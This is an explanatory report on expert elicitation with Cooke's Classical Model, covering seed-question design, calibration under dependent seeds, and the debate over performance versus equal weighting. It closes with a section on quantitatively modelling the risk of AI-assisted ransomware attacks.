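The experts' explanations of recent ice loss suggest that knowing past measurements and predicting future losses may be very different tasks. At the 2018 workshops, 22 experts considered whether recent losses came mainly from outside influences, such as human-caused warming, or from the climate's natural variability. For Greenland, they attributed about 87% to outside influences. For West Antarctica, they split almost evenly, at 49% to 51%, much as the panel had on the combined question six years earlier. If West Antarctica's recent losses are mostly natural variation, knowing those measurements well is little help in predicting how the ice will respond to 5 °C of warming.

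In addition, the seed questions tested only the experts' ranges for single quantities, while the upper tail of the forecast depends partly on their judgments of how the processes are connected. Hanea and Nane cite two studies that compared these skills and found that experts who were better at one tended to be worse at the other. The 2019 study nevertheless used the same weights for both. This affects the 178 cm figure more than the median, since extreme totals mostly arise when several processes raise sea level sharply at the same time.

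The panel's calibration score of 0.63 is evidence about how it handles measurable glaciology, but much weaker evidence that the sea has a 5% chance of rising by more than the stated amount. This doesn't make equal weights the better choice, because the 12 low-scoring experts faced the same unfamiliar future and had given ranges that were too narrow even for the present.

### How the IPCC used the 2019 study

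The 2021 physical science volume of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report used the study to assess extreme sea-level rise, but not for its main projections. For very high emissions, it projected a likely total rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, based on processes in which it had at least medium confidence. It also made a separate, low-confidence projection using the experts' forecasts and a model that includes collapsing ice cliffs, and concluded from this that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out.

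Observations will not settle the matter soon, because the study's ranges are so wide. If the ice sheets kept adding 0.76 mm a year to sea level, their assumed rate for 2000–2010, they would add just under 4 cm by 2050 and just under 8 cm by 2100. Each total is within the 90% range for that date in both scenarios. To exceed the top of the 5 °C range for 2050, which is 38 cm, the ice sheets would have to average ten times that rate over the half-century.

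## Seed questions that worked and seed questions that failed

The ice-sheet panels answered seed questions about the recent past and target questions about 2100. Analysts classify seed questions by gaps of this kind. A seed can come from the same subject as the targets or from an adjacent one. It can also be a prediction, whose answer nobody has yet, or a retrodiction, whose answer already exists but is not known to the experts. Hanea and Nane rank the four combinations like this:

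| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

In one example of the best kind of seed question, a panel meets in November 2019 to forecast what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The seed questions are about the figures for 2015–2018, which will appear in a World Health Organization report due in December. Those years are over, but the experts can't look up the answers yet.

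A seed question can be closely related to one target question and less related to another. Questions based on confidential records of salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces are retrodictions on the same subject if the study is about those provinces, but on an adjacent subject if it is about the whole European Union. Sometimes only adjacent seeds exist. When a parasite was found in a species of oyster it had not infected before, there were no data on that combination, so the analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster.

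Hanea and Nane offer the ranking as general guidance and say that most studies use one of the two "reasonably desirable" kinds. Experts are also less likely to recognise predictions as seed questions and can answer them at home, whereas someone has to sit with the experts, in person or by video, while they answer retrodictions.

### Rules for writing seed questions

Seed questions should make experts reason their way to an answer, as they will for the target questions, rather than just recall a published figure. In the training slides *Classical model*, Colson also tells analysts to avoid anything the experts could google. Unpublished official data are the usual source, according to TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *Questions of interest and calibration questions*, and ideally the true values become available soon after the experts answer. The background reading that organisers send out must not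 contain the answers.

Hanea and Nane want seeds in exactly the same format as the targets, because they see no reason to think that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They also want the seeds to be diverse, and balanced across disciplines if the study covers more than one. They strongly recommend asking a couple of specialists to help find and word the questions. Those specialists can't serve on the panel, which is a drawback in a small field.

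Early advice was to use eight to ten seeds, however many targets there were. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 targets. They say they base this on experience, not on studies of how quickly experts tire. Finding that many seeds takes time. Cooke and Goossens estimate that most of their studies took one to three months of one person's work, and say that leaving out the seeds would save some of it.

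Cooke and Goossens report that performance on general-knowledge questions does not predict performance in an expert's own field, citing the 1988 paper that first proposed the method. A general-knowledge test also would not have shown the technical teachers' advantage over their students. General-knowledge questions would, however, be much easier to prepare, since an analyst could take them from an almanac and use them for every panel.

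### Office rents, where the targets came in

In the Dutch office-rent study, where one portfolio manager received all the weight, the 16 seeds were rent indices for prime offices in Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht in each of four quarters. The 15 targets were rents for properties that an investment firm managed. The analysts collected the real rents a year later, so this is one of the few studies whose targets could be checked.

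When Cooke and Goossens scored all 31 values together, the calibration score for performance weighting rose from 0.33 on the seeds alone to 0.82, and the score for equal weighting fell from 0.06 to 0.005.

The rise in the performance-weighted score is good evidence for performance weighting in this study. If the same manager had all the weight both times, the two scores are consistent with that manager's ranges missing three of the 16 seeds and none of the 15 targets. The fall in the equal-weighted score is weaker evidence, because a test with more questions is stricter. If the true rents had followed the same pattern on the targets as on the seeds, the equal-weighted score would have fallen even further, to about 0.002.

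However, rents in one country in one year tend to move together. Twelve of the 16 seed values fell below the equal-weighted medians, which suggests that the market was weaker than most of the panel expected. A manager who was more pessimistic than the rest could have done well on both the seeds and the targets through the same piece of luck.

In another Dutch study, the seeds and targets were the same quantity. At the close of trading, experts estimated the Amsterdam stock exchange's opening price for the next day. Performance weighting and equal weighting both had calibration scores of 0.95. Yet the experts predicted the price no better than a simple historical average, presumably because the closing price already reflected whatever they knew. A good calibration score shows that experts' ranges are about right, but not that the experts can predict better than a basic statistic.

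### Space debris and missing knowledge

In an early study of space debris, seven experts estimated how much debris would be in orbit over the following ten years. The seeds were the numbers of tracked pieces that entered orbit between 1961 and 1986.

Cooke and Goossens call this choice of seeds unsuccessful because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply to them. The seeds concern the same material and come from real measurements, but the experts did not know the figures year by year. They gave generic answers that assumed steady growth, while the actual figures varied almost at random.

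A good pooled score does not prove that the seed questions suited the panel. In this panel, the best individual expert scored only 0.0001, but performance weighting scored 0.78 and equal weighting 0.90, the second-highest equal-weighted score among the 45 panels. The analysts had also adjusted the calibration power to improve the pooled result. The equal-weighted distribution was very spread out, with an information score of just 0.15, probably because the experts' narrow ranges disagreed so much that averaging them covered almost everything.

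These seeds could not show which experts were good at forecasting debris from a physical model, because somebody who guesses badly at the launch history of the 1960s may still forecast debris well. One could still defend the seeds as a test of whether experts recognise their own ignorance. When an expert protests that she doesn't know the answer, Cooke and Goossens advise the analyst to reply that nobody does and that she should give a very wide range. The debris experts should have given such ranges, and their low scores do count against them.

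### River levels and extreme floods

A study of Dutch dike rings, which are closed loops of flood defences, had seeds that matched the targets much more closely. The 17 experts estimated the ratio between the water level predicted by a model and the level measured at stations. The water was about 2 metres above the baseline in the seeds and more than 3.5 metres above it in the targets.

These seed questions fully satisfy the rule about format, and the experts had to think about the same model for both the seed and target questions. The weakness is that the seeds cover ordinary water levels, while the targets cover extreme ones. The model's errors could be larger at 3.5 metres, or go in the other direction, and an expert who knows how it behaves at 2 metres may not know that. Nobody can check this without measurements from enough extreme floods. The seeds can still identify experts who misjudge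 the model even in familiar conditions.

Performance weighting had a calibration score of 0.40 in this study, compared with 0.05 for equal weighting. Unusually, equal weighting was more informative, so the advantage of performance weighting came from its lower precision.

It is hard to say how much evidence these scores provide, because the 47 true values were repeated measurements from a smaller number of stations, and each expert gave one answer for several of them. An expert who misjudged one station would therefore miss several values at once. Cooke and Goossens say that they cut the effective number of seeds to ten when comparing this study with others, although their table of results still lists 47.

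### Twenty-one questions about political violence

Seeds can be related even when each has its own answer. Yuri Calleo examines this in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, where one example is a panel on political violence. The panel's 21 seeds covered terrorist attacks, insurgencies and high-casualty conflicts in eight world regions and five periods. Eight of them asked how many terrorist attacks occurred in 2016, one for each region.

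Suppose a worldwide surge in terrorism put all eight of those figures above an expert's 95% quantiles, while the other 13 true values fell almost exactly where they should. Her calibration score would be below 0.0001, because the calculation counts her failure to foresee one event as eight separate failures.

Her probabilities may have been right. An expert can correctly say that each region has a 5% chance of exceeding her upper quantile while knowing that if one does, the others probably will too. The usual test also assumes that the seeds are independent, which she never claimed.

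Calleo simulated experts whose ranges were exactly right. With 30 independent seeds, 5.2% of them scored below 0.05, about the share a test at the 5% level should reject. When nearby seeds were strongly related, the figure rose to 25.8%. At the same strength of dependence, the test rejected more of these experts as the number of seeds grew, from 10.3% with ten seeds to 62.3% with 100.

### Counting related seeds

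Calleo corrects for this by calculating how many independent seeds a related set is equivalent to. He divides the number of seeds by the design effect, survey statisticians' term for the factor by which the relationships increase the random variation in the bin counts. With a design effect of 2, 20 related seeds count as 10 independent ones.

The simplest correction replaces *N* in the calibration formula with this effective number. This is mathematically the same as lowering the calibration power in the existing software, a setting analysts have had no principled way to choose. Calleo proposes estimating it from how the seed questions are related, which would leave analysts less room to adjust it until the result looks good.

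To estimate the relationships, he records each seed's quantity, region and period, and assumes that seeds differing in more of these respects are less correlated. The correlation is between where the true values fall within an expert's distributions. For most experts on the political-violence panel, the baseline estimate was about 0.36 for seeds that differed in one respect, 0.13 for two and 0.05 for all three.

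Calleo also analysed a second panel on terrorism and conflict and one on oil markets and economic growth. The table shows the results and, for each panel, the score of one expert whose standing depended on the correction. The ranges show how the figures changed when Calleo varied his assumptions.

| Panel | Seeds | Effective seeds: baseline (range) | Usual calibration score | Corrected score: baseline (range) |
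|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | 10.9 (8.2–15.2) | below 0.001 | 0.047 (0.011–0.100) |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | 13.0 (10.3–14.8) | 0.015 | 0.079 (0.017–0.145) |
| Oil and growth | 20 | 10.9 (7.8–13.6) | 0.011 | 0.107 (0.057–0.212) |

The baseline estimate is that 18 to 21 seeds carry as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones. It seems fairly certain that the seeds were related, since a statistical test rejected independence on all three panels, but the exact numbers are much less certain. Calleo had to limit how far the correlation could extend between seeds that differed in several respects, and his estimates hit that limit every time. For the political-violence panel, loosening the limit reduced the number of effective seeds to 8.2, and tightening it gave 13.6. Treating seeds as related only if they shared a region gave 15.2 and fitted the data slightly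 better than the baseline.

If most of the true values are higher than an expert expected, she may be biased, or one unexpected event may have raised many of them together. With only one set of true values, more analysis of the same answers would not show which explanation is right. Calleo suggests using historical data on the same quantities, which would show how strongly they usually move together.

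The baseline correction made little difference for most of the political-violence panel. All 15 experts who answered every seed had scores below 0.001 on the usual test. After the correction, the best had 0.047, the next 0.009, and the other 13 were still below 0.001. Related seeds made the panel look worse than it was, but Calleo concludes that it was poorly calibrated under every set of assumptions.

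The effect on older studies could be larger. In 45 published studies, 75% of the 453 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. If every set of seeds had a design effect of 2, that share would fall to 53%, and in 44% of the studies more than 5% of the weight would move between experts. Calleo chose 2 as an illustration, because these calculations used no information about how the seeds were related.

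### A ceiling on what more seeds can add

If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least *ρ*, Calleo's results imply that

effective seeds ≤ *N* / (1 + 0.271 × (*N* − 1) × *ρ*).

As *N* grows, the right-hand side approaches 3.684/*ρ*, so with a minimum correlation of 0.25, no number of seeds could be worth more than about 15 independent ones. Ten seeds are worth at most 6.2, 30 at most 10.1, and 100 at most 13.0.

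The figure of 3.684 applies to the usual 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. It assumes that the seeds are related in the way normally distributed variables are and that every pair is correlated. If even one pair is unrelated, *ρ* is zero and the formula gives no ceiling, although the other correlations still reduce the effective number of seeds. The correlations also depend on the expert, because someone who knows more about what drives the seeds is less likely to be surprised by several of them at once.

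The most relevant seed questions come from the same subject as the targets, and often from the same set of measurements, so they are also the most likely to be affected by the same unexpected event. Seeds from unrelated subjects are closer to independent but less informative about the targets. A mixture is probably the best compromise. Recording the region, period and quantity of each seed at the start takes almost no effort and lets someone estimate the dependence later.

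### How often the test detects overconfidence

Even a test with independent seeds can miss an expert whose ranges are far too narrow. Calleo simulated experts whose medians were right but whose ranges were only 65% as wide as they should have been. If the errors follow a normal distribution, such an expert's 90% ranges contain the truth about 71% of the time. With 30 independent seeds, 65% of these experts scored below 0.05, so the test missed about one in three.

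Most studies have fewer seeds than that. The same test would detect such an expert about 27% of the time with ten independent seeds and about 40% of the time with 15. Hanea and Nane's higher minimum therefore helps, but the test will still usually miss this degree of overconfidence in a panel that meets it.

Larger calibration errors are much easier to detect. With 30 independent seed questions, the test detected 96% of experts whose ranges were half the correct width, but only 23% of those whose ranges were 80% of the correct width, so a very low score is much more informative than a passing one.

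Experts whose ranges are too narrow are harder to detect when the seed questions are related. With Calleo's correction, the test detected 51% of the experts whose ranges were 65% of the correct width when it used 30 moderately related seeds, and 34% when it used 30 strongly related ones, even when he gave the correction the true correlations. Without the correction, the test flagged 72% of these experts in the strongly related case, but it also flagged 28% of the experts whose ranges were exactly right.

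## Do performance weights beat equal weights on new questions?

A panel can do well on its seed questions and still do badly on the questions the study was meant to answer. Supporters and critics of the Classical Model have argued since 2008 about how well its weights perform on questions that weren't used to set them. Most of the evidence comes from the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens published that year, known as the Delft database, and from 49 later studies that ran up to 2019.

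Performance weights could beat equal weights by producing better-calibrated ranges (ones that contain the truth about as often as they should), narrower ranges, or best guesses closer to the truth. The evidence differs for each, and much of the dispute comes from combining calibration and narrowness into one score.

### The record on the seed questions

Performance weighting almost always wins on the seed questions used to set the weights. Cooke and Goossens found that it beat both equal weighting and the best single expert in 27 of their 45 panels. In 15 others, one expert had all the weight, so the performance-weighted answer was simply that expert's answer. In 33 later studies, Colson and Cooke found that performance weighting had a higher combined score than equal weighting in 31, a higher information score in 32 and a higher calibration score in 26. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, in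 *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, count 76 wins in 78 studies overall.

The advantage in calibration is less consistent. In a later analysis of 63 studies, performance weights gave clearly better calibration in 51% of the studies and equal weights did in 8%. There was no clear difference in the remaining studies, about 41%.

Only 133 of the 516 experts in the 49 later studies, about a quarter, had calibration scores above 0.05, but Cooke and colleagues found that most panels had at least one such expert. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, about two thirds of the panels had at least two and a fifth had none. There is therefore something to gain from identifying the good experts, if seed questions can be used to do it.

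None of this shows how the weights do on new questions. Performance weights are almost certain to score at least as well as the best expert, because giving the best-calibrated expert all the weight is one of the options the analyst tries. The comparison with equal weights is also biased towards performance weights, though less so. Even if everyone on a panel were equally skilled, some would score better than others by luck. Performance weighting would give those experts more weight, which would raise the pooled score on the same seed questions but not on any others.

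Researchers rarely learn the true values of the target questions, so they usually can't test the weights on them. Colson and Cooke report that analysts collected these values for only two of the 45 panels in the Delft database and for none of the 33 later studies. Researchers have therefore used cross-validation, in which they set the weights on some of the seeds (the training set) and score the pooled distributions on the rest (the test set).

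### Leaving out one question at a time

Robert Clemen began the dispute in his 2008 comment on the method. For each seed, he recalculated the weights from the other seeds and tested the pooled distributions on the one he had left out. Lin and Cheng (2009) applied the same procedure to a larger set of studies. Neither analysis found a clear advantage for performance weights.

Cooke objected that this test is biased. Removing a question that an expert badly misjudged improves the expert's record, so the expert gets more weight on that question.

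The effect can be large. Suppose two equally informative experts each answer ten seeds. Each expert's ranges miss four true values, two too low and two too high, and the experts miss different ones. The other six true values are evenly split around each expert's medians. With all ten seeds, both experts have a calibration score of 0.10 and get half the weight. If the analyst removes a seed that the first expert missed, that expert's score rises to 0.27 and the second expert's falls to 0.06. The first expert then gets about 81% of the weight for predicting the value that he or she missed. The reverse happens on the seeds that the second expert missed. On eight of the ten questions, performance weighting therefore gives most of the weight to the expert who was wrong, while equal weights stay the same.

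Leaving out one question at a time does harm here because calibration scores are so sensitive to single questions, though statisticians often leave out single observations with little harm. That sensitivity is also a weakness of the Classical Model, because it makes the weights depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst happened to choose.

A second objection concerns the data in a 2008 paper by Lin and Cheng. In *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2016) compared the paper's scores with the published ones. He could not identify the panel in six of the 28 studies, and many of the other scores differed widely from the published ones. For a panel on movable flood barriers, Lin and Cheng gave performance weighting a combined score of 0.06, while the published score was 0.54.

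These discrepancies are a reason to distrust the exact numbers, but they rarely change which method scores better. In the 21 studies for which Cooke lists both sets of scores, performance weighting beats equal weighting in all 21 by the published figures and in 19 by Lin and Cheng's. These scores are on the same seed questions that set the weights, so they do not show how the errors affected the later cross-validation. The bias from leaving out single questions is a stronger objection than these discrepancies.

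### Larger test sets

Other researchers held back more seeds at a time. Cooke (2008) split the seeds in half. Flandoli and colleagues (2011) drew 500 random training sets of a fixed size for each of their cases and scored the pooled distributions on the remaining seeds. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) used every possible way to divide a study's seeds into two groups. Ten seeds give 1,022 possible training sets and 16 give 65,534, so they had to break up the studies with the most seeds. They concluded that performance weights generally did better than equal weights.

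According to Cooke, only Eggstaff and colleagues had checked their program against Excalibur. He found that Flandoli and colleagues' program chose the cut-off incorrectly and confused two kinds of background distribution. Two of Flandoli and colleagues' cases, a study called Pbearl (seven seeds for training and eight for testing) and a Vesuvius panel (eight of each), were small enough to check with Eggstaff's program.

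| Study and program | Calibration, performance / equal | Information, performance / equal | Combined, performance / equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pbearl, Flandoli | 0.229 / 0.273 | 0.407 / 0.167 | 0.093 / 0.046 |
| Pbearl, Eggstaff | 0.149 / 0.271 | 0.617 / 0.167 | 0.072 / 0.046 |
| Vesuvius, Flandoli | 0.449 / 0.519 | 0.896 / 0.720 | 0.377 / 0.365 |
| Vesuvius, Eggstaff | 0.277 / 0.520 | 1.176 / 0.756 | 0.231 / 0.380 |

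The corrected figures are worse for performance weights in both studies. On the Vesuvius panel, performance weights narrowly beat equal weights before the correction but clearly lost after it. In both programs' results, equal weights were better calibrated on the held-back seed questions and performance weights were more informative.

The size of the training set matters because a study has so few seeds to divide. If the training set is small, the analyst can hardly tell the experts apart, so the weights are mostly noise and may be very different from the ones the study used. But a larger training set leaves fewer seeds for testing, and with a small test set the analyst can hardly tell the two pooled distributions apart. In a 2017 paper, Colson and Cooke settled on training with 80% of the seeds. For a study with ten seeds, the analyst trains on each of the 45 possible sets of eight, tests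 on the other two seeds, and averages the results. By this measure, performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 later studies.

### What the wins consist of

Cooke and colleagues repeated the exercise after the collection had grown to 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42. If each study were an independent coin toss, the chance of at least 42 wins would be about 1 in 5.5 million. The studies are not quite independent, because six assessed grants for enrolling children in health insurance and four covered antibiotic resistance in different European countries. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain so many wins.

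Performance weighting typically won by a modest margin, with a combined score 1.63 times that of equal weighting (geometric mean). The gain came entirely from information, since performance weighting had a lower average calibration score on the held-back seeds (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting). Cooke and colleagues describe the lower calibration as a modest penalty that the extra information more than makes up for.

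Whether performance weights beat equal weights depends on what the client needs. Nearly half of the 49 studies had ten seed questions, which leaves two for the test. Calibration normally dominates the combined score, but it cannot in a test this small. If both true values fall inside the pooled 90% ranges, the calibration score is 0.94 when they fall on opposite sides of the medians and 0.36 when they fall on the same side. If one falls outside its range, the score is 0.19. Narrower ranges can outweigh differences of this size.

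The same arithmetic makes it hard to tell which method is better calibrated. On two independent questions, perfectly calibrated ranges would score 0.56 on average. Ranges so wide that they always contained the truth would score 0.65, because excessive width is almost impossible to detect with two questions. Part of equal weighting's lead may therefore come from ranges that are too wide. But performance weighting's score of 0.43 is low enough to suggest that its ranges miss the truth somewhat too often on new questions.

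So cross-validation supports the claim that performance weights give narrower ranges without a collapse in calibration, but not the claim that they give better calibration. A fisheries manager choosing between policies of similar cost might accept narrower ranges at some risk to calibration, while someone deciding how high to build a sea wall might not.

The gain also depends on how well calibrated the best expert is. Where that expert's calibration score was above 0.5, performance weighting's combined score on held-back seeds averaged 2.1 times that of equal weighting. For other panels, the ratio was only 1.2. Colson and Cooke found no link between the gain and the number of experts, the number of seeds, or whether analysts interviewed experts singly or together. An analyst can use the seeds to judge whether the panel seems to contain an excellent expert, and can rely less on the weights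 if it does not.

Cooke and colleagues accept a further limitation of cross-validation, which is that it validates the method in general and not the weights of any particular study. They illustrate this with the 2018 ice-sheet panel, whose 16 seeds allow 560 training sets of 13. Eight experts received weight on at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. The test therefore scored hundreds of different weightings, many quite unlike the one in the published forecast.

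Splitting seeds at random causes another problem when the seeds are related. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo points out that if one surprise moved many of the true values in the same direction, a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set, so an expert who happened to be right about the surprise does well on both. Calleo suggests keeping related seeds together so that the test set contains different surprises. The random splits in these studies do not do this, so their results may make performance weights look better than they are.

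### The case for leaving the weights equal

The strongest general argument against performance weighting came from the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, published with several replies in *Risk Analysis* in 2015. They argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of an expert's knowledge of a subject. They also pointed to the practical difficulties of evaluating experts.

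The Classical Model's scores may not be reliable (similar when the measurement is repeated) or valid (measuring what they are supposed to). A different set of seed questions can change the weights completely, as it did on the ice-sheet panel. A low score may also reflect inexperience with stating ranges rather than ignorance of the subject.

Equal weighting is also harder to beat than it seems. Hemming and colleagues explain that averaging works because people with different information make different errors, which partly cancel. Group members can even be biased, as long as each knows something relevant. Groups of five to 12 get most of the benefit, and nobody has to write seed questions. If an analyst gives nearly all the weight to one or two people, much less of the error cancels, so those people have to be much better than the rest to make up for it.

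Cooke's reply cited the record of past studies. In their rejoinder, *There Is Data, and Then There Is Data*, Bolger and Rowe argued that only experiments could show whether unequal weights are useful. This demand is fair, because the panels in the database were commissioned to answer practical questions, and their analysts chose the seeds, experts and procedures case by case. An experiment could assign experts to panels at random and score both methods on a separate set of questions with known answers.

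Cooke and colleagues complain that defenders of equal weights seem to carry no burden of proof beyond raising doubts about performance weights. They have a point, since equal weighting is also a choice and can give bad answers. But equal weighting is cheaper, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that performance weighting is worth the extra money.

Colson and Cooke report that Granger Morgan takes a third position, arguing that combining experts' judgments into a single distribution is not always best. If two experts disagree because they believe in different physical models, a decision-maker may learn more from seeing both answers than from any average of them.

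### Are the differences between experts luck?

To examine reliability, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke developed a test of what they call the random expert hypothesis, which is that experts on a panel score differently only because of chance, such as a bad day or an unlucky choice of seed questions. If that were true, it would not matter which expert had given which answer.

The test therefore shuffles the answers. On a panel of 15, the first shuffled "expert" gets an answer to each seed from a randomly chosen panellist, with a separate draw for each seed. The second draws from the answers that remain, and so on until the fifteenth gets what is left. The analysts score this shuffled panel, repeat the process 1,000 times, and see where the real panel falls among the results.

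Suppose half of a panel gives good ranges and scores well, while the other half gives ranges that are far too narrow. After the answers are shuffled among the experts, nearly everyone has a mixture of good and bad answers and scores badly, so the average calibration score drops. If all the panellists were equally good, shuffling would make little difference.

Cooke and colleagues applied the test to all 49 studies. The real panel's average calibration score was above the median of the shuffled results in 42 studies and in the top 5% in 20, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Using the exact positions, they calculated that the probability of such a result under the random expert hypothesis was about 1 in 290 billion. For the score of the best expert on each panel, the probability was about 3 in a million. The differences tended to be clearer on panels with more seeds.

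This is convincing evidence that experts differ in some lasting way, at least within a study. Cooke and colleagues estimate that if someone concluded this about every one of the 49 panels, the conclusion would be wrong for about 11. (They get this by adding up p-values, so it is only a rough guide.)

Rejecting the random expert hypothesis doesn't require rejecting equal weighting, although they argue that it does because equal weighting assumes the hypothesis. Someone can believe that experts differ and still weight them equally, because ten seed questions measure the differences too crudely to improve on a simple average. The lasting difference may also be something other than skill, such as a pessimism that happened to suit one set of related seed questions, and shuffling won't show whether that pessimism will be right on new ones.

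### Best guesses

The third possible advantage is more accurate best guesses, although the weights are not designed to provide them. The median of the performance-weighted distribution had a smaller typical error than the simple average of the experts' medians in 37 of the 49 studies. Cooke and colleagues' calculations imply that its errors were only a little over a third smaller, although they describe its predictions as 58% closer to the truth. Part of that reduction comes from averaging distributions instead of medians.

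Clients who want only a best guess could also take a performance-weighted average of the experts' medians, which is simple to calculate. Errors were 43% larger with the unweighted average.

Cooke and colleagues warn that the gain varies a great deal from question to question. The gain is probably smaller on new questions, since these figures come from the seed questions used to set the weights.

### Panels that discuss first

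Most of these studies compare the two kinds of weights on answers that experts gave separately. Hemming and colleagues asked whether performance weights still help after experts have discussed the questions. They used the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss one another's estimates before privately making their final ones. The experts gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, then said how confident they were that the truth lay between the two extremes. Earlier research had found that asking in this order reduces overconfidence.

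In Hemming and colleagues' case study, 58 volunteers in eight groups answered 13 questions by email about what future monitoring of the Great Barrier Reef would find, such as the amount of bleached coral at a particular reef. The researchers had already found that a group's average was often more accurate and better calibrated than its middle-ranking member. Some individuals beat their group, but nobody could have picked them out by their credentials.

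Hemming and colleagues found that performance weights could improve on the groups' equal-weighted answers, but that this wasn't guaranteed in advance. They think seed questions are mainly useful for showing which way of combining answers works best for a given panel, even if that is equal weighting. This argument for the method is more modest than Cooke's and easier to defend. It also means an analyst has to write the seed questions before learning whether they will make any difference.

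In 2020, Hemming and other colleagues described a reliability assessment for Australia's Department of Defence in which the average expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only 36% of the time. Discussion and equal weighting improved calibration, and performance weighting then made the result more precise. This is much the same pattern as in the cross-validation studies.

### How many experts to keep

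The cut-off may reduce the method's advantage. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 seeds and then 40 new questions. In one version, half of the experts had flaws such as bias or overconfidence. In the other, six were perfectly calibrated and two had mild flaws. Some of the experts also knew more than others.

Calleo scored the results with the quantile score, also called pinball loss, which avoids the problems of p-values on small tests. For the 95% quantile, a true value above it adds a penalty of 0.95 points per unit of distance, and a true value below it adds 0.05 points per unit. The penalties for the other two quantiles work the same way. Experts minimize their expected total penalty by stating the quantiles they believe. Ranges that are too wide add to the penalty, as do missed values.

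The table gives the total penalty as a fraction of the penalty for equal weights, so lower is better. "Optimised" weights use the cut-off with the best combined score on the seeds. The others use no cut-off.

| Relationship between seeds | Half flawed, optimised | Half flawed, no cut-off | Mostly sound, optimised | Mostly sound, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.952 | 0.830 | 1.013 | 0.840 |
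| Moderate | 0.940 | 0.826 | 0.981 | 0.829 |
| Strong | 0.960 | 0.834 | 0.945 | 0.808 |

Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the penalty by 16% to 19%. With the optimised cut-off, they reduced it by at most 6%, and in one case they did slightly worse than equal weights.

The likely reason is that the optimised cut-off leaves too few experts. With it, the weight was as concentrated as in a panel of fewer than 1.5 equally weighted experts, compared with about 3 to 4.5 without a cut-off. It also did not reliably remove the flawed experts. On the mostly sound panel with unrelated seeds, the two flawed experts received 16% of the weight with the optimised cut-off and 12% without one.

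Calleo's simulated experts had exactly the same flaws on the new questions as on the seed questions, so the study assumes that performance carries over and cannot show that it does for real experts. The simulation does show that, even under this assumption, choosing the cut-off that looks best on 20 seed questions can lose most of the benefit.

Analysts could keep using the method but set a very low cut-off, which would retain nearly every expert whose score isn't extremely low. The long-run reward for honesty holds with any cut-off above zero. The organisers of the 2018 ice-sheet study similarly lowered their cut-off to keep eight experts instead of two.

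## Cyberattacks aided by AI: which model inputs can be tested

AI companies mostly manage risk by testing what a system can do and adding safeguards once it passes a threshold. These tests do not estimate how much harm would follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the harm directly, using methods from nuclear safety and other industries. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Like the reactor-accident models, these need many numbers that nobody has measured, so experts have to estimate them.

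### From an attack to a yearly loss

Each scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a method. The nine range from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. In the one that the human experts worked on, criminals break into small firms through software exposed to the internet, copy and encrypt the firms' files, and demand a ransom. The expected loss in a year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per successful attack.

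To estimate the chance of success, the team divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things attackers try to do, such as getting into a network or spreading through it. An attack fails if any step fails, so the model multiplies together the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that the previous one did.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which reran the ransomware panel with language models, gives some of the starting values. Without AI, 10 attackers make 200 attempts a year each. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so each successful attack brings in an average of $165,000. For three of the steps, the team's best guesses of the chance of success were 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights and 90% for collecting the files. If those were the only steps, 31.5% of the 2,000 attempts would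 succeed, and the ransoms would total about $104 million a year. The full model has more steps, adds the cost of recovery and gives each input a range. A computer simulation repeatedly draws a value from each range to produce a distribution for the loss.

To estimate the effect of AI, the experts consider a hypothetical system whose ability is defined by the hardest task it can reliably solve. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The experts then estimate what each input would be if attackers had that system. Because the answers are tied to tasks, analysts can reuse them when a better AI system appears.

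### Who supplied the numbers

The team set the values for attacks without AI using news reports, official figures, security companies' publications and case studies. An outside expert reviewed each scenario, and the team usually accepted the suggested changes. The evidence is thin because, as Murray and colleagues explain, attackers publish little about their operations and mostly mention successes, while victims often keep quiet and can report only the attacks they detect.

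The team tested one reviewer by changing three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario to false values, writing reasons to support them, and warning the reviewer that some values might be false. In all three cases, the reviewer's comments leaned towards the original value. For running malicious code, the original value was 50%, the false one was 85%, and the reviewer suggested about 60%. This shows that a reviewer can notice a large change, but not that the original value was right. The reasons given for 50% and for 85% both cited the same statistic, that 6% of one company's security alerts concerned suspicious scripts.

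To estimate the effect of AI, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with an online discussion between two rounds of answers. With ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to give 50 best guesses per round, each with a range and a confidence level. The experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different specialists.

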